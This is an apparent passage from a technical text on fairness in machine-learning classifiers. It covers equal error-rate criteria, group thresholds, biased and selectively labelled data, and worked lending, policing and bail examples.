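Equalized odds is harder to reach because the FPRs must match too, which puts both groups at the same point on the plot. If one curve lies above the other, they meet only at the corners, where the lender approves everybody or nobody. The lender can get round this by giving a group two thresholds. It approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides at random for the people in between. This can produce any point below the group's curve, so the best common point lies on the lower of the two curves.

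In the case from the running example where x predicts less well in group B, the groups are equally large, half of each would repay, and both kinds of error cost the same.

| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0 | 0 | 84% | 69% | 16% | 31% | 23.4% |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.21 | −0.29 | 79% | 79% | 11% | 42% | 24.0% |
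| Equalized odds | 1.27 or −1.27, at random | 0 | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% | 30.9% |

Equalising true-positive rates adds less than one percentage point to the average error, but some group A applicants who would repay no longer get loans, and group B's false-positive rate rises to 42%. Equalised odds makes decisions about group A as inaccurate as those about group B, by deciding 59% of A's applications at random, and does not benefit group B.

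Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible one given the features and the group, some classifier built from thresholds on it has the lowest expected loss of all classifiers that satisfy the criterion. If the score is only close to the best, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference in TPR or FPR between it and the best score, over all groups and thresholds. A difference of 2 points could therefore add nearly 6 points of error. The method needs only total counts for each group and score, so a developer can apply it to a purchased score without seeing how the vendor trained it. Hardt and colleagues still recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

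#### American credit scores

In a case study of credit scores from 2003, people counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The lender lost about 4.6 times as much by lending to a defaulter as by refusing someone who would have repaid. With one threshold for everyone, or with the most profitable threshold for each race, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify.

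Under equality of opportunity, each race's threshold fell between the most profitable one and the one that parity required. Parity left the lender with 69.8% of the maximum profit, less than either equality of opportunity or equalized odds. Equalized odds was less profitable than equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. These figures illustrate the method better than they describe a real lender's profits, because at a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on some account but only about 2% on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the first measure because it made the differences between the criteria easier to see.

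### Building the constraint into training

A developer can also ask the learning algorithm for the lowest error among classifiers whose TPR gap is no larger than some tolerance. The usual approach puts a price, λ, on the gap and raises it until the gap is small enough. When the model can use group membership, the answer is again a threshold for each group. By the formula in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026), the lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least

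1 / (2 − λ/π_A) in group A and 1 / (2 + λ/π_B) in group B,

where π_A and π_B are the shares of all records that belong to repayers from A and from B. With λ at zero, both thresholds are 50%.

With files from 500 repayers and 500 defaulters in A, and 125 repayers and 500 defaulters in B, a λ of 0.115 equalises the TPRs and puts the thresholds at 62% for A and 29% for B. Both thresholds correspond to an x of 0.24, where each group has a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 11%. Training meets the constraint partly by lowering A's TPR from 84% to 78%, because this produces fewer errors in the files than raising B's TPR to 84%. A lender that wants to protect A's repayers can keep A's threshold on x at 0 and lower B's from 0.69 to 0.

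The same reasoning applies when a positive prediction is a burden. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives group thresholds for equal false-positive rates as well as equal true-positive rates.

Constrained training has a clearer advantage when the lender can use group membership during training but not in its decisions. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) sets out the best classifier both with and without group membership as an input. Without it, the classifier can respond only to what the other features reveal about the group, which may be too little. If x is 1 higher for everyone in B and the lender has no other feature, no single threshold gives equal TPRs unless it approves everybody or nobody. Thresholds of 0 for A and 1 for B would equalise them without losing any accuracy.

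When the group is available, the two methods perform similarly. *The Pokémon Theorem* compared them on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Exponentiated gradient, a constrained training method that repeatedly refits the model with adjusted weights, came close to the best possible trade-off when the tolerance was tight. Hardt and colleagues' method solves the optimisation problem that defines that trade-off. Methods that tried to remove group information from the features mostly did much worse.

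### Small groups

A group threshold is imprecise when it is set from few held-out records. If the lender has 60 held-out repayers from B and picks the threshold that approves 84% of them, the real TPR could easily be anywhere from 75% to 93%. Holding back more repayers would narrow that range but leave fewer for training.

Constrained training does not need to hold records back if it measures the TPR gap on the training data. This fails when a large network has memorised those data, because its training TPR is close to 100% in every group. Even with accurate probabilities, the number of records that Sharma and colleagues prove sufficient grows quickly as a group shrinks. For a given λ, it rises 16-fold when the share of records that are positives from that group halves. Fewer records may be enough in practice, because this is a worst-case guarantee.

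*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses the scarce records for both training and adjustment. It trains 21 classifiers on top of one pretrained image network, each on a different part of the data, and adjusts each one on records held back from its own training. The final prediction is a majority vote. Every classifier also estimates the patient's group from the image, so the system does not need a recorded group to make a decision.

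They tested this on photographs of skin conditions in which the smallest group had 60 positives. They measured the best accuracy achievable at a required minimum TPR, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. The new method scored 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for an ordinary ensemble with group thresholds and 51.3% for ordinary training. On eye images used to detect glaucoma, the ensemble with group thresholds still had a TPR gap of more than 11 points. The evidence that the new method narrows gaps is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. On the skin photographs, its remaining gap was 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 for a single model with adjusted predictions, but a difference that small means little with so few positives.

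Rystrøm and colleagues prefer a minimum TPR for every group to an equal one in medicine, because a classifier that calls everyone healthy has equal TPRs of zero. For a developer who wants to be about 95% sure of a TPR of at least k in future, their analysis gives a target for the validation records:

k + 1.645 √[ k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n) ],

where m is the number of positives in the validation sample and n the number in the later test. With 60 of each, the developer must aim for 84% to be confident of 70%.

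### When the constraint recovers the best classifier

So far, equal TPRs have come at some cost in accuracy, but that cost was measured on the lender's own files. Blum and Stangl prove that when the files are skewed, the constraint can lead to the most accurate classifier for the real population. They assume the following:

- Each group has its own best classifier, and the two approve the same share of their groups.
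- Everyone's true label differs from the best classifier's prediction with the same probability η, which is below ½. The groups' base rates are therefore equal.
- Group B makes up a share r of the population, and the records from group A are faithful.
- Each of B's positives stays in the records with probability β₊ and each of its negatives with probability β₋. Each positive that stays is recorded as a negative with probability ν. None of this depends on the person's features.
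- The developer has unlimited records.

Under these assumptions, the classifier with the fewest errors in the skewed records, among those with equal TPRs in the same records, is the best classifier for the population if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

Suppose there are 3,600 applicants, a quarter of them from group B, and the best classifier would approve half of each group. Let η be ⅓, so that two-thirds of the people the classifier approves would repay, as would one-third of those it refuses. The files are missing a random two-thirds of the group B applicants who would repay, but include everyone else.

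| Applicants | Repayers on file | Defaulters on file |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved by the best classifier | 900 | 450 |
| Group A, refused by it | 450 | 900 |
| Group B, approved by it | 100 (of 300) | 150 |
| Group B, refused by it | 50 (of 150) | 300 |

In group B's records, the best classifier makes 200 errors and refusing everyone makes only 150, so unconstrained training refuses the whole group. Half of B's real applicants would have repaid, so half of these refusals are wrong. The best classifier would have been wrong about only a third of them.

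Equality of opportunity rules this out unless the lender also refuses everybody in group A, which would produce 1,500 errors on file, compared with 1,100 for the best classifier. The best classifier has a TPR of 67% in both groups in the files, so it satisfies the constraint and constrained training chooses it. The left sides of the first and second inequalities are 2/9 and 7/18 respectively.

#### How the proof works

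Dropping or mislabelling positives at random doesn't change the share of the remaining positives that a classifier approves, which is its true-positive rate. The best classifier has equal true-positive rates across groups in the population, so it also has equal rates in the skewed records.

The rest of the proof rules out the alternatives to the best classifier. If an alternative refuses some people whom the best classifier approves and also approves some whom the best classifier refuses, undoing a little of each in the right proportion keeps the TPR fixed and reduces the errors on file. This leaves only alternatives that depart from the best classifier in one direction, and equal TPRs force them to depart equally far in both groups. Their error changes linearly with the size of the departure, so it is lowest either at the best classifier or at an extreme, where everybody is refused or everybody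 is approved. The two inequalities mean that the best classifier has a lower error than either extreme.

If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below ⅓, the inequalities hold for any amount of dropping or mislabelling short of a total loss, because group A has enough clear records to outweigh the damage in B. When the first inequality fails, constrained training does worse than unconstrained training. For example, if B makes up 40% of the population, η is 0.4 and only one in ten of B's positives remains, the left side of that inequality is −0.016 and constrained training rejects everyone in both groups.

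#### Other constraints and weighting

Equalized odds also recovers the best classifier when the records are only missing positives. It fails when some of group B's positives are mislabelled as negatives, because the best classifier then appears to have a higher false-positive rate in B. Demographic parity fails even without mislabelling. If half of each group would repay but the records omit half of B's repayers, a perfect classifier approves half of A's records but only a third of B's.

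Weighting B's records to match A's base rate works when records are either missing or mislabelled, but can fail when both faults occur. Suppose 60 of B's 240 applicants would repay and a perfect classifier exists. Two-thirds of B's 180 defaulters are missing from the files, and half of its repayers are recorded as defaulters. That leaves 120 records, of which 30 are positive. The recorded base rate is 25%, the true rate in both groups, so weighting changes nothing. But B's true repayers now have 30 positive records and 30 negative ones, so refusing all of B and using the perfect classifier each produce 30 errors against the recorded labels. With slightly more mislabelling, refusing all of B would produce fewer errors. Equality of opportunity still recovers the perfect classifier, because refusing B's recorded repayers would require refusing A's as well.

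#### Weaker assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, offer a shorter explanation of why this works. If q is a person's real chance of being positive, the chance that the skewed records show is

(1 − ν)q / [q + c(1 − q)], where c = β₋/β₊.

For the lender that lost three in four of B's repayers, c is 4, so a real chance of 50% looks like 20%. This distortion doesn't change the order of people within a group, so some threshold on the distorted chance selects the same people as the right threshold on the real one.

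They prove that when η is the same for everybody, the best classifier can be recovered only if the two inequalities hold. If η varies from person to person up to a limit below ½, and the base rates are equal, then the same inequalities with the limit in place of η are sufficient. Further results cover demographic parity, classifiers that may decline to decide some cases, and distortions that change over time.

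This explains why constrained training moved the lender's threshold for B only to 0.24, not to 0. The theorem assumes that, for each person, one outcome is clearly more likely than the other. In the running example, the chance of repaying rises smoothly with x and is about 50% near the threshold. The limit is then ½, and the first inequality fails as soon as any repayers are missing. Constrained training still helps, especially when group B is small. If B were a tenth of the applicants, the common threshold would be 0.04 and the TPR 83%.

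All these results still assume that the best classifier for the population already has equal TPRs. They also assume that records are lost at random, because otherwise the TPRs measured in the files, and any thresholds based on them, would be wrong.

### Two populations behind the same files

The lender's files contain 125 repayers from group B. There may have been 500, with the rest missing from the files, or the files may be complete and only 20% of B's applicants would repay. The records are the same in both cases, so every model, ROC curve and fairness test based on them is also the same.

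| Threshold for B | TPR in B | FPR in B | Error if repayers are missing | Error if the files are complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 62% | 5% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.24 | 78% | 11% | 17% | 13% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If repayers are missing from the files, moving group B's threshold from 0.69 to 0 gives the group the best possible rule. For every 1,000 applicants in group B, the lender then makes 110 more loans to people who repay and 57 more to people who default. If the files are complete, the lender makes 44 more loans to people who repay and 91 more to people who default after the same change, and B's error rate rises from 11% to 16%.

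Choosing between the two requires evidence from outside the files, such as a reliable repayment rate for comparable applicants. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In such a case, support for assuming equal base rates has to come from independent evidence about offending rather than from arrest records.

A lender that is unsure which explanation is right can set a threshold between the two extremes. If it thinks the explanations are equally likely, its best estimate of B's base rate is 35%, and a threshold of 0.31 gives the lowest expected error. If it is more confident that repayers are missing, it should set a lower threshold.

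Complete records with correct labels may not be enough to determine whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations. In one, the best score combines an applicant's financial history with a feature that only reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which affects repayment directly and differs between the groups. The two situations are constructed so that labels, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both. No test that uses only those three can therefore distinguish a score that profiles people by group from one that measures a relevant characteristic that differs between groups.

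### What equal error rates cost when base rates differ

If the files are complete, equal error rates have a real price. For any classifier with the same TPR and FPR in two groups with different base rates, *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − S/D),

where p is the overall base rate, S is the gap in selection rates and D is the gap in base rates. Among the 1,625 applicants in the files, p is 38% and D is 30 points. At a threshold of 0.24 for both groups, the approval rates differ by 20 points, so the error must be at least 13%. It is in fact 15%, against 14% without any constraint. If the lender also wanted approval rates within 10 points of each other, at least 26% of its decisions would be wrong.

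In the paper's experiments, the whole loss from equalized odds fell on the easier-to-predict group, as it did in the earlier table when a coin flip decided most of A's applications. The paper measured how well a rule separates the two outcomes by subtracting its FPR from its TPR. By this measure, the best rule with equal error rates did as well for the harder-to-predict group as any threshold could, in all 30 combinations of a dataset and a random split.

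Some of the accuracy that developers lose when they limit the TPR gap is due to their methods. Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error for each permitted TPR gap, using only predicted probabilities and group membership. On artificial data, photographs and Adult, several existing methods had higher errors than this estimate. Some did so even when the permitted gap was too wide to require any correction, possibly because they overfitted. A developer can use the estimate to check whether a better method would reduce the error before attributing it to the constraint. But probabilities learned from skewed files give the trade-off for those files, so the estimate can't show which of the two populations the lender faces.

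### The objection that error rates reflect risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against equal error rates as a goal. A group's TPR averages over everyone who would repay, including people far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the lender treats borderline applicants. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier can therefore have unequal TPRs, a problem called infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and applying the same threshold to everyone.

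Suppose the lender's files are complete. The rule with equal TPRs requires applicants in group A to have a 62% chance of repaying and those in group B a 29% chance, so it refuses someone in A with a 60% chance and approves someone in B with a 30% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel think such adjustments can harm members of every group because they misclassify people in each.

Error rates can also improve without anyone receiving better treatment. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of police who arrest more innocent people, whom a risk score then rates as low risk. If the score wrongly rated 30 of 100 innocent defendants as high risk, arresting another 100 innocent people whom it rated as low risk would cut the false-positive rate from 30% to 15% without helping the original 30.

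*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that tightening fairness constraints made predictions less accurate and increased infra-marginality in all its datasets. In one artificial dataset, the share of positive predictions that were wrong rose in both groups under a constraint meant to equalise it. These results are only indirect evidence about equality of opportunity, because they concern other constraints.

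Three replies limit the objection. Hardt and colleagues observe that, because prediction is uncertain, the best score can be more closely tied to group membership than the outcome is. In the lender's complete files, 50% of A and 20% of B repay, a difference of 30 points. The lowest-error rule approves 50% of A and 16% of B, a difference of 34 points, so the uncertainty disadvantages B's creditworthy applicants.

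A single cut-off is also no fairer than the information behind it. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be accurate on average for everyone while it turns away creditworthy people from poorer areas. Similarly, when x predicted less well in group B, a lender that required everyone to have an estimated 80% chance of repaying approved 62% of repayers in group A and 19% of those in group B. The lender treated people with equal estimated risk equally, but the TPR gap was still a sign that it knew too little about group B.

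The third reply is that the argument assumes accurate estimates of risk. If three in four of B's repayers are missing from the training data, applicants in B need a true repayment chance of 80% to meet a cut-off of 50% on the estimated chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unrepresentative data and biased labels can corrupt estimates, and they want developers to correct the data. They also accept that using one cut-off for every group isn't always right, for example when lending on easier terms to one group would improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

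Their objection is therefore strongest when outside evidence confirms a difference in base rates and the features predict equally well in both groups. Without that evidence, a lender that dismisses a TPR gap as a difference in risk is assuming a difference that it needs to check.

### Group thresholds in discrimination law

A group threshold can treat two people with the same record differently because of their race or sex, which discrimination law often forbids. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on those grounds, among others. Public bodies are also bound by the Constitution's equal protection clause. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel described an exception for some race-conscious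 policies, such as university admissions aimed at diversity. The Supreme Court largely ended that exception in 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

American law has also treated some practices as discriminatory because of their effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma requirement held back Black workers and had little to do with job performance. This doctrine, called disparate impact, could give an employer a reason to investigate a gap in true-positive rates, but it doesn't permit different cut-offs for different races. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority.

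European Union directives on race (2000) and sex (2004) prohibit less favourable treatment in access to goods and services, but allow member states to compensate for disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has read such exceptions narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men for public jobs, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) it ended an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Neither case concerned error rates, but they suggest that a lender would struggle to defend automatic thresholds by sex or race. The exception in Article 4a of the AI Act concerns data protection and doesn't make unequal thresholds lawful.

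If the gap in TPRs comes from the sample, the lender may not need group thresholds. In the running example, if the lender weights the training data correctly to account for B's missing repayers, the best threshold is 0 for both groups, and this shared threshold gives equal TPRs.

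## When past decisions determined who is in the data

Group thresholds and constrained training both rely on true-positive rates measured in the lender's files. Those rates are accurate if repayers are missing from the files at random, but people are often missing because of a decision someone made about them. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A court learns whether defendants would miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases them. Police data on who carries a weapon come from the people officers choose to search.

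Outcomes like these are called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. Medicine has an older term, "verification bias," because doctors usually confirm a disease only in patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on this bias back to 1983. The problem affects evaluation as much as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

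### How screening inflates a true-positive rate

Suppose repayment is again the positive label, and 100 applicants in group B would repay. Of these, 60 have high credit scores and 40 have low ones. Past lenders approved all the high scorers and a quarter of the low scorers. A new rule accepts only high scorers.

| Group B's repayers | All applicants | On file | On file, with low scorers weighted by 4 |
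|---|---|---|---|
| High score, accepted by the new rule | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Low score, refused by it | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| TPR | 60% | 86% | 60% |

The rule's TPR is 86% in the files but 60% among all applicants, because the files leave out 30 applicants who would have repaid but never got a loan, and the rule would refuse them too. If nobody screened group A and its TPR among all applicants is 86%, the two groups have equal TPRs in the files despite a real gap of 26 points.

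A lender that checks its current policy against its own loans gets an even more misleading answer. It knows the outcomes only of people it approved, so its TPR appears to be 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a TPR gap measured this way is always zero, no matter which applicants the lender refuses.

### Equal rates in the files, unequal rates outside them

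Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out when a classifier with equal TPRs in such files will have unequal ones in use. For a threshold t, let F(t) be the share of a group's repayers who score t or less, which is the group's miss rate. The error from reading that rate off the files is

Δ(t) = F(t) on file − F(t) among all applicants.

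If thresholds t_A and t_B give the groups equal TPRs on file, the gap among all applicants is

TPR_A − TPR_B = Δ_A(t_A) − Δ_B(t_B).

In the example, Δ_A is zero. Group B's miss rate is 14% in the recorded data, but its true miss rate is 40%, so Δ_B is −26 points and the gap is 26 points in A's favour.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". In its strong form, past lenders approved even low-scoring applicants from group A, so that A's repayers in the data have lower scores than A's repayers in general, while in group B they approved only repayers with unusually high scores. A classifier with equal TPRs in the data then cannot favour B, and under a slightly stricter condition it disadvantages B unless it approves or refuses everybody.

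Few lenders would seek out low scorers in any group, so Kallus and Zhou also prove a weaker version. In this version, the repayers on file may have unusually high scores in both groups, and B still loses if the distortion is larger in B at every threshold the lender might use.

In the running example, suppose the groups are identical, with repayers averaging an x of 1, but past lenders required an x of at least 0 from group A and at least 1 from group B. The files then contain 84% of A's repayers and 50% of B's. To give both groups a TPR of 80% among the applicants on file, the lender sets thresholds of 0.55 for A and 1.25 for B. Among all applicants, the TPRs are 67% for A and 40% for B.

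Any single threshold would have treated these two groups equally, so the fairness adjustment created the gap. With a threshold of 0.55 for everyone, the TPR in the files would be 80% for A and 100% for B. A lender that trusted those figures would conclude that A was worse off and make it harder for B to get a loan.

In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou found the same effect under less extreme screening. Every classifier that equalised the TPRs on file at a level between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the group that past lenders had treated more harshly.

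A selection rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it. In one experiment with records of credit card holders, the tenth with the lowest incomes were deleted and everyone else was treated as the training data. Over a range of thresholds, equalised classifiers then disadvantaged people below the median age, who tended to earn less. When people were instead deleted by income per dependant, which had almost no correlation with age, the older group was disadvantaged. Either result would be hard to guess without knowing how people entered the data.

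### Weighting by the chance of selection

An ordinary group weight doesn't help, because it multiplies all of B's repayers by the same number and leaves their TPR unchanged. The weight has to reflect each person's own chance of getting into the files:

w = 1 / (probability of selection, given the person's features and group).

The corrected TPR for a group is then

(total weight of its repayers on file whom the classifier accepts) / (total weight of all its repayers on file).

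Low scorers in group B had a one-in-four chance of selection, so each gets a weight of 4 and the TPR is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. A developer can predict the direction of the correction by comparing average weights. If the repayers whom the classifier misses have a higher average weight than those it accepts, the true TPR is lower than the unweighted TPR.

The method for estimating the probabilities depends on what the records contain. A lender that keeps rejected applications can fit a model that predicts past approval from the features and take the reciprocal of each predicted probability. Police stop records contain only people whom officers stopped, so an analyst needs separate population data to compare how common each kind of person is in the stop records and in the population. With the corrected rates, the developer can set group thresholds by the method of Hardt and colleagues as usual.

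As with any heavily weighted estimate, a few records can decide the result, which here rests on 10 low scorers.

### Stop and frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou applied the weights to the New York Police Department's "stop, question and frisk" programme, which let officers stop people on reasonable suspicion and sometimes search them. Officers made around 600,000 stops in 2011, and about 90% led to no evidence of a crime. Officers had to file a report on each stop, with its location, the reasons for suspicion and a description of the person.

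They trained a logistic regression on these reports to predict whether a search would find a weapon on someone whom officers suspected of carrying one. They imagined the police using it to choose whom to stop. The positive label here means innocent, so equality of opportunity requires innocent people of every group to have the same chance of being left alone. A miss is an innocent person whom the classifier targets.

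The target population was the city's residents. Kallus and Zhou took the number of people of each race in each police precinct from the 2010 American Community Survey and weighted the stops to match those proportions, capping the weights at 10. The table gives the share of innocent people targeted by two classifiers, one with equal TPRs in the stop data and one that also had equal FPRs there.

| Group | Equality of opportunity: stop data | Equality of opportunity: city-wide | Equalized odds: stop data | Equalized odds: city-wide |
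|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

Under the first classifier, an innocent white Hispanic person was nearly twice as likely to be targeted city-wide as an innocent white person, although the stop data showed no difference between the two groups. Enforcing equalized odds narrowed the city-wide gap from 9 percentage points to 7, but more innocent people in every group were targeted. With equalized odds, the classifier missed 20% of the people carrying weapons in every group in the stop data, but city-wide it missed an estimated 22% of white people and 12% of white Hispanic people who carried them.

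Kallus and Zhou had no data on the behaviour of people whom officers didn't stop, so their estimates depend on the strong assumption that, within a precinct and race, these people would have had the same recorded reasons for suspicion as the people in the stop data. Most residents walking down a street give officers no reason for suspicion, so the figures describe a reweighted set of stops better than they describe the whole city.

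The assumption also means that the recorded reasons for a stop carry no further bias once precinct and race are known. But the judge in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a case about discrimination in the programme, noted that reasons such as "furtive movement" could stand in for race. The study also gives no confidence intervals. It is good evidence that rates that are equal in stop data may not be equal in a population with a different geography, but weaker evidence of how large the gaps are.

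### When weighting fails

Weights can correct for past selection only to the extent that it depended on available features. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from lending where selection also depended on other information. Staff may override a credit score because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's features, or a new privacy rule may stop the lender from using a feature that influenced past approvals.

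Suppose group B has 100 low scorers, of whom 40 would repay. If past lenders had approved a random quarter of them, the files would hold 25, including 10 repayers, and the weight of 4 would be right. Suppose instead that lenders interviewed all 100 and approved only 16, again including 10 repayers. The approval rate is 16%, so each gets a weight of 6.25. The weighted files then appear to contain 62.5 low-scoring repayers instead of 40, and the TPR appears to be 49% instead of 60%. The weights can't correct this error because the interviewers used information that the files don't record.

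Unrecorded factors can reverse the expected bias. A judge who holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, and relies partly on impressions from the hearing, will release only those who seem especially safe. The released defendants may then pose less risk than their records suggest, and a model trained on them could underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general. The proof that harshly screened groups stay disadvantaged doesn't rule this out, because it compares the scores of people in the data with those of the whole group.

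Weights also can't represent people who had no chance of selection, such as the group B applicants whom past lenders refused because their x was below 1. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain every factor that influenced decisions. They propose adding data based on cases where experts decide consistently. This helps if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, it would build that prejudice into the labels.

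### Filling in outcomes for rejected applicants

Lenders have long guessed how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method labels all of them as defaulters. Other methods predict their outcomes with a model trained on accepted applicants, sometimes raising the predicted risk of default on the assumption that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with similar scores.

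Errors in these guesses feed directly into the TPR. If a lender accepts 60 of B's repayers and refuses 40, but its model predicts that only 20 of the people it refused would have repaid, the TPR appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%. Labelling everybody it refused as a defaulter raises the apparent TPR to 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that a group's measured TPR equals its true TPR times

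1 − rε/φ,

where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, ε is the average amount by which the model overpredicts repayment among them, and φ is the share of the whole group that counts as repayers after the guesses. A lender that optimises for a small measured gap can therefore achieve one by exploiting its model's mistakes. The paper's algorithm estimates those mistakes by weighting the outcomes of people whom earlier policies accepted, and it rewards the lender for trying out more varied decisions. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair and as profitable as a system that knew every outcome.

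#### A test with randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues could compare the guesses with real outcomes because the lender Monedo had randomly approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain, including ones it would normally have rejected. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

Screening may not explain all of that difference. The main dataset has 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the combined default rate would be only 58%, so the dataset can't represent the same pool of applicants as the random sample. It may leave out many rejected applications, since Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants.

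The researchers tested several ways of predicting how well a credit score would perform in the random sample. The figures below are the typical errors in predicting the score's AUROC and the default rate among applicants who would be approved based on the score.

| Method | Error in AUROC | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted applicants, weighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
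| Accepted and rejected applicants, with outcomes drawn from estimated probabilities | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Weighting made little difference. The last method estimates each rejected applicant's chance of default, draws outcomes from those chances many times and averages the results. In simulations, it worked better than using only accepted applicants, even when the estimates were poor.

Using guessed outcomes to train a better model was less successful. In the simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues' training method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selection. They concluded that reject inference has modest potential for training and that better evaluation is more promising. But they didn't compare demographic groups, and a method that predicts overall performance accurately can still make large errors about a small group.

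### Bounds instead of a single figure

When nobody can justify a guess about the missing outcomes, an auditor can report the range of TPRs consistent with the files. In the example with interviews, lenders refused 84 of B's low scorers. The new rule's TPR is 86% (60 out of 70) if none of those 84 would have repaid, and 39% (60 out of 154) if all of them would have.

That range is too wide to be very useful, but a modest assumption narrows it. Of the 16 low scorers who got loans, 10 repaid, or 62.5%. If the refused low scorers would have repaid at between half that rate and the full rate, the TPR must be between 49% and 62%, which includes the true value of 60%. If group A's TPR is 86%, the auditor can conclude under this assumption that group B's is at least 24 points lower, without knowing exactly how the interviewers chose.

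*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a way to estimate such bounds and shows how they widen as the analyst allows for more influence from unrecorded factors. In its simulations, the estimates were close to the true bounds on average. The analyst still has to choose how much influence to allow for, so a report should give the bounds for several choices.

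Sometimes an auditor can recommend a change without resolving the uncertainty about missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a test for whether the existing algorithm could be a defensible compromise between accuracy and fairness under any possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, the paper constructs another algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Fairness here means equal selection rates, so the result doesn't guarantee a smaller TPR gap. For other fairness measures, the method needs the same two conditions as weighting.

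### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Because the judges see similar defendants, a lenient judge's cases show what happens when people a strict judge would have detained go free. Suppose 28% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of the defendants they see, and 30% do when judges release 80%. Extending a straight line through these figures gives 34% for a judge who releases everybody. This estimates the misconduct rate among all defendants, even if the judges relied on information they never recorded.

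*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applied this idea to bail hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The positive label was misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again, so it burdens the defendant. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. No judge released everybody, but some released 85% or more, so the estimates did not have to be extrapolated very far.

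A conventional risk score trained only on released defendants rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Using the judges to correct for selection cut the score's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial difference.

Most of that difference came from the inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and convictions raised the predicted risk. Arnold and colleagues then subtracted from each input the part associated with race among equally risky defendants. This removed the racial difference, and the error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional score's. Selective labels had mainly made the score less accurate, and correcting for them alone would not have made it fair.

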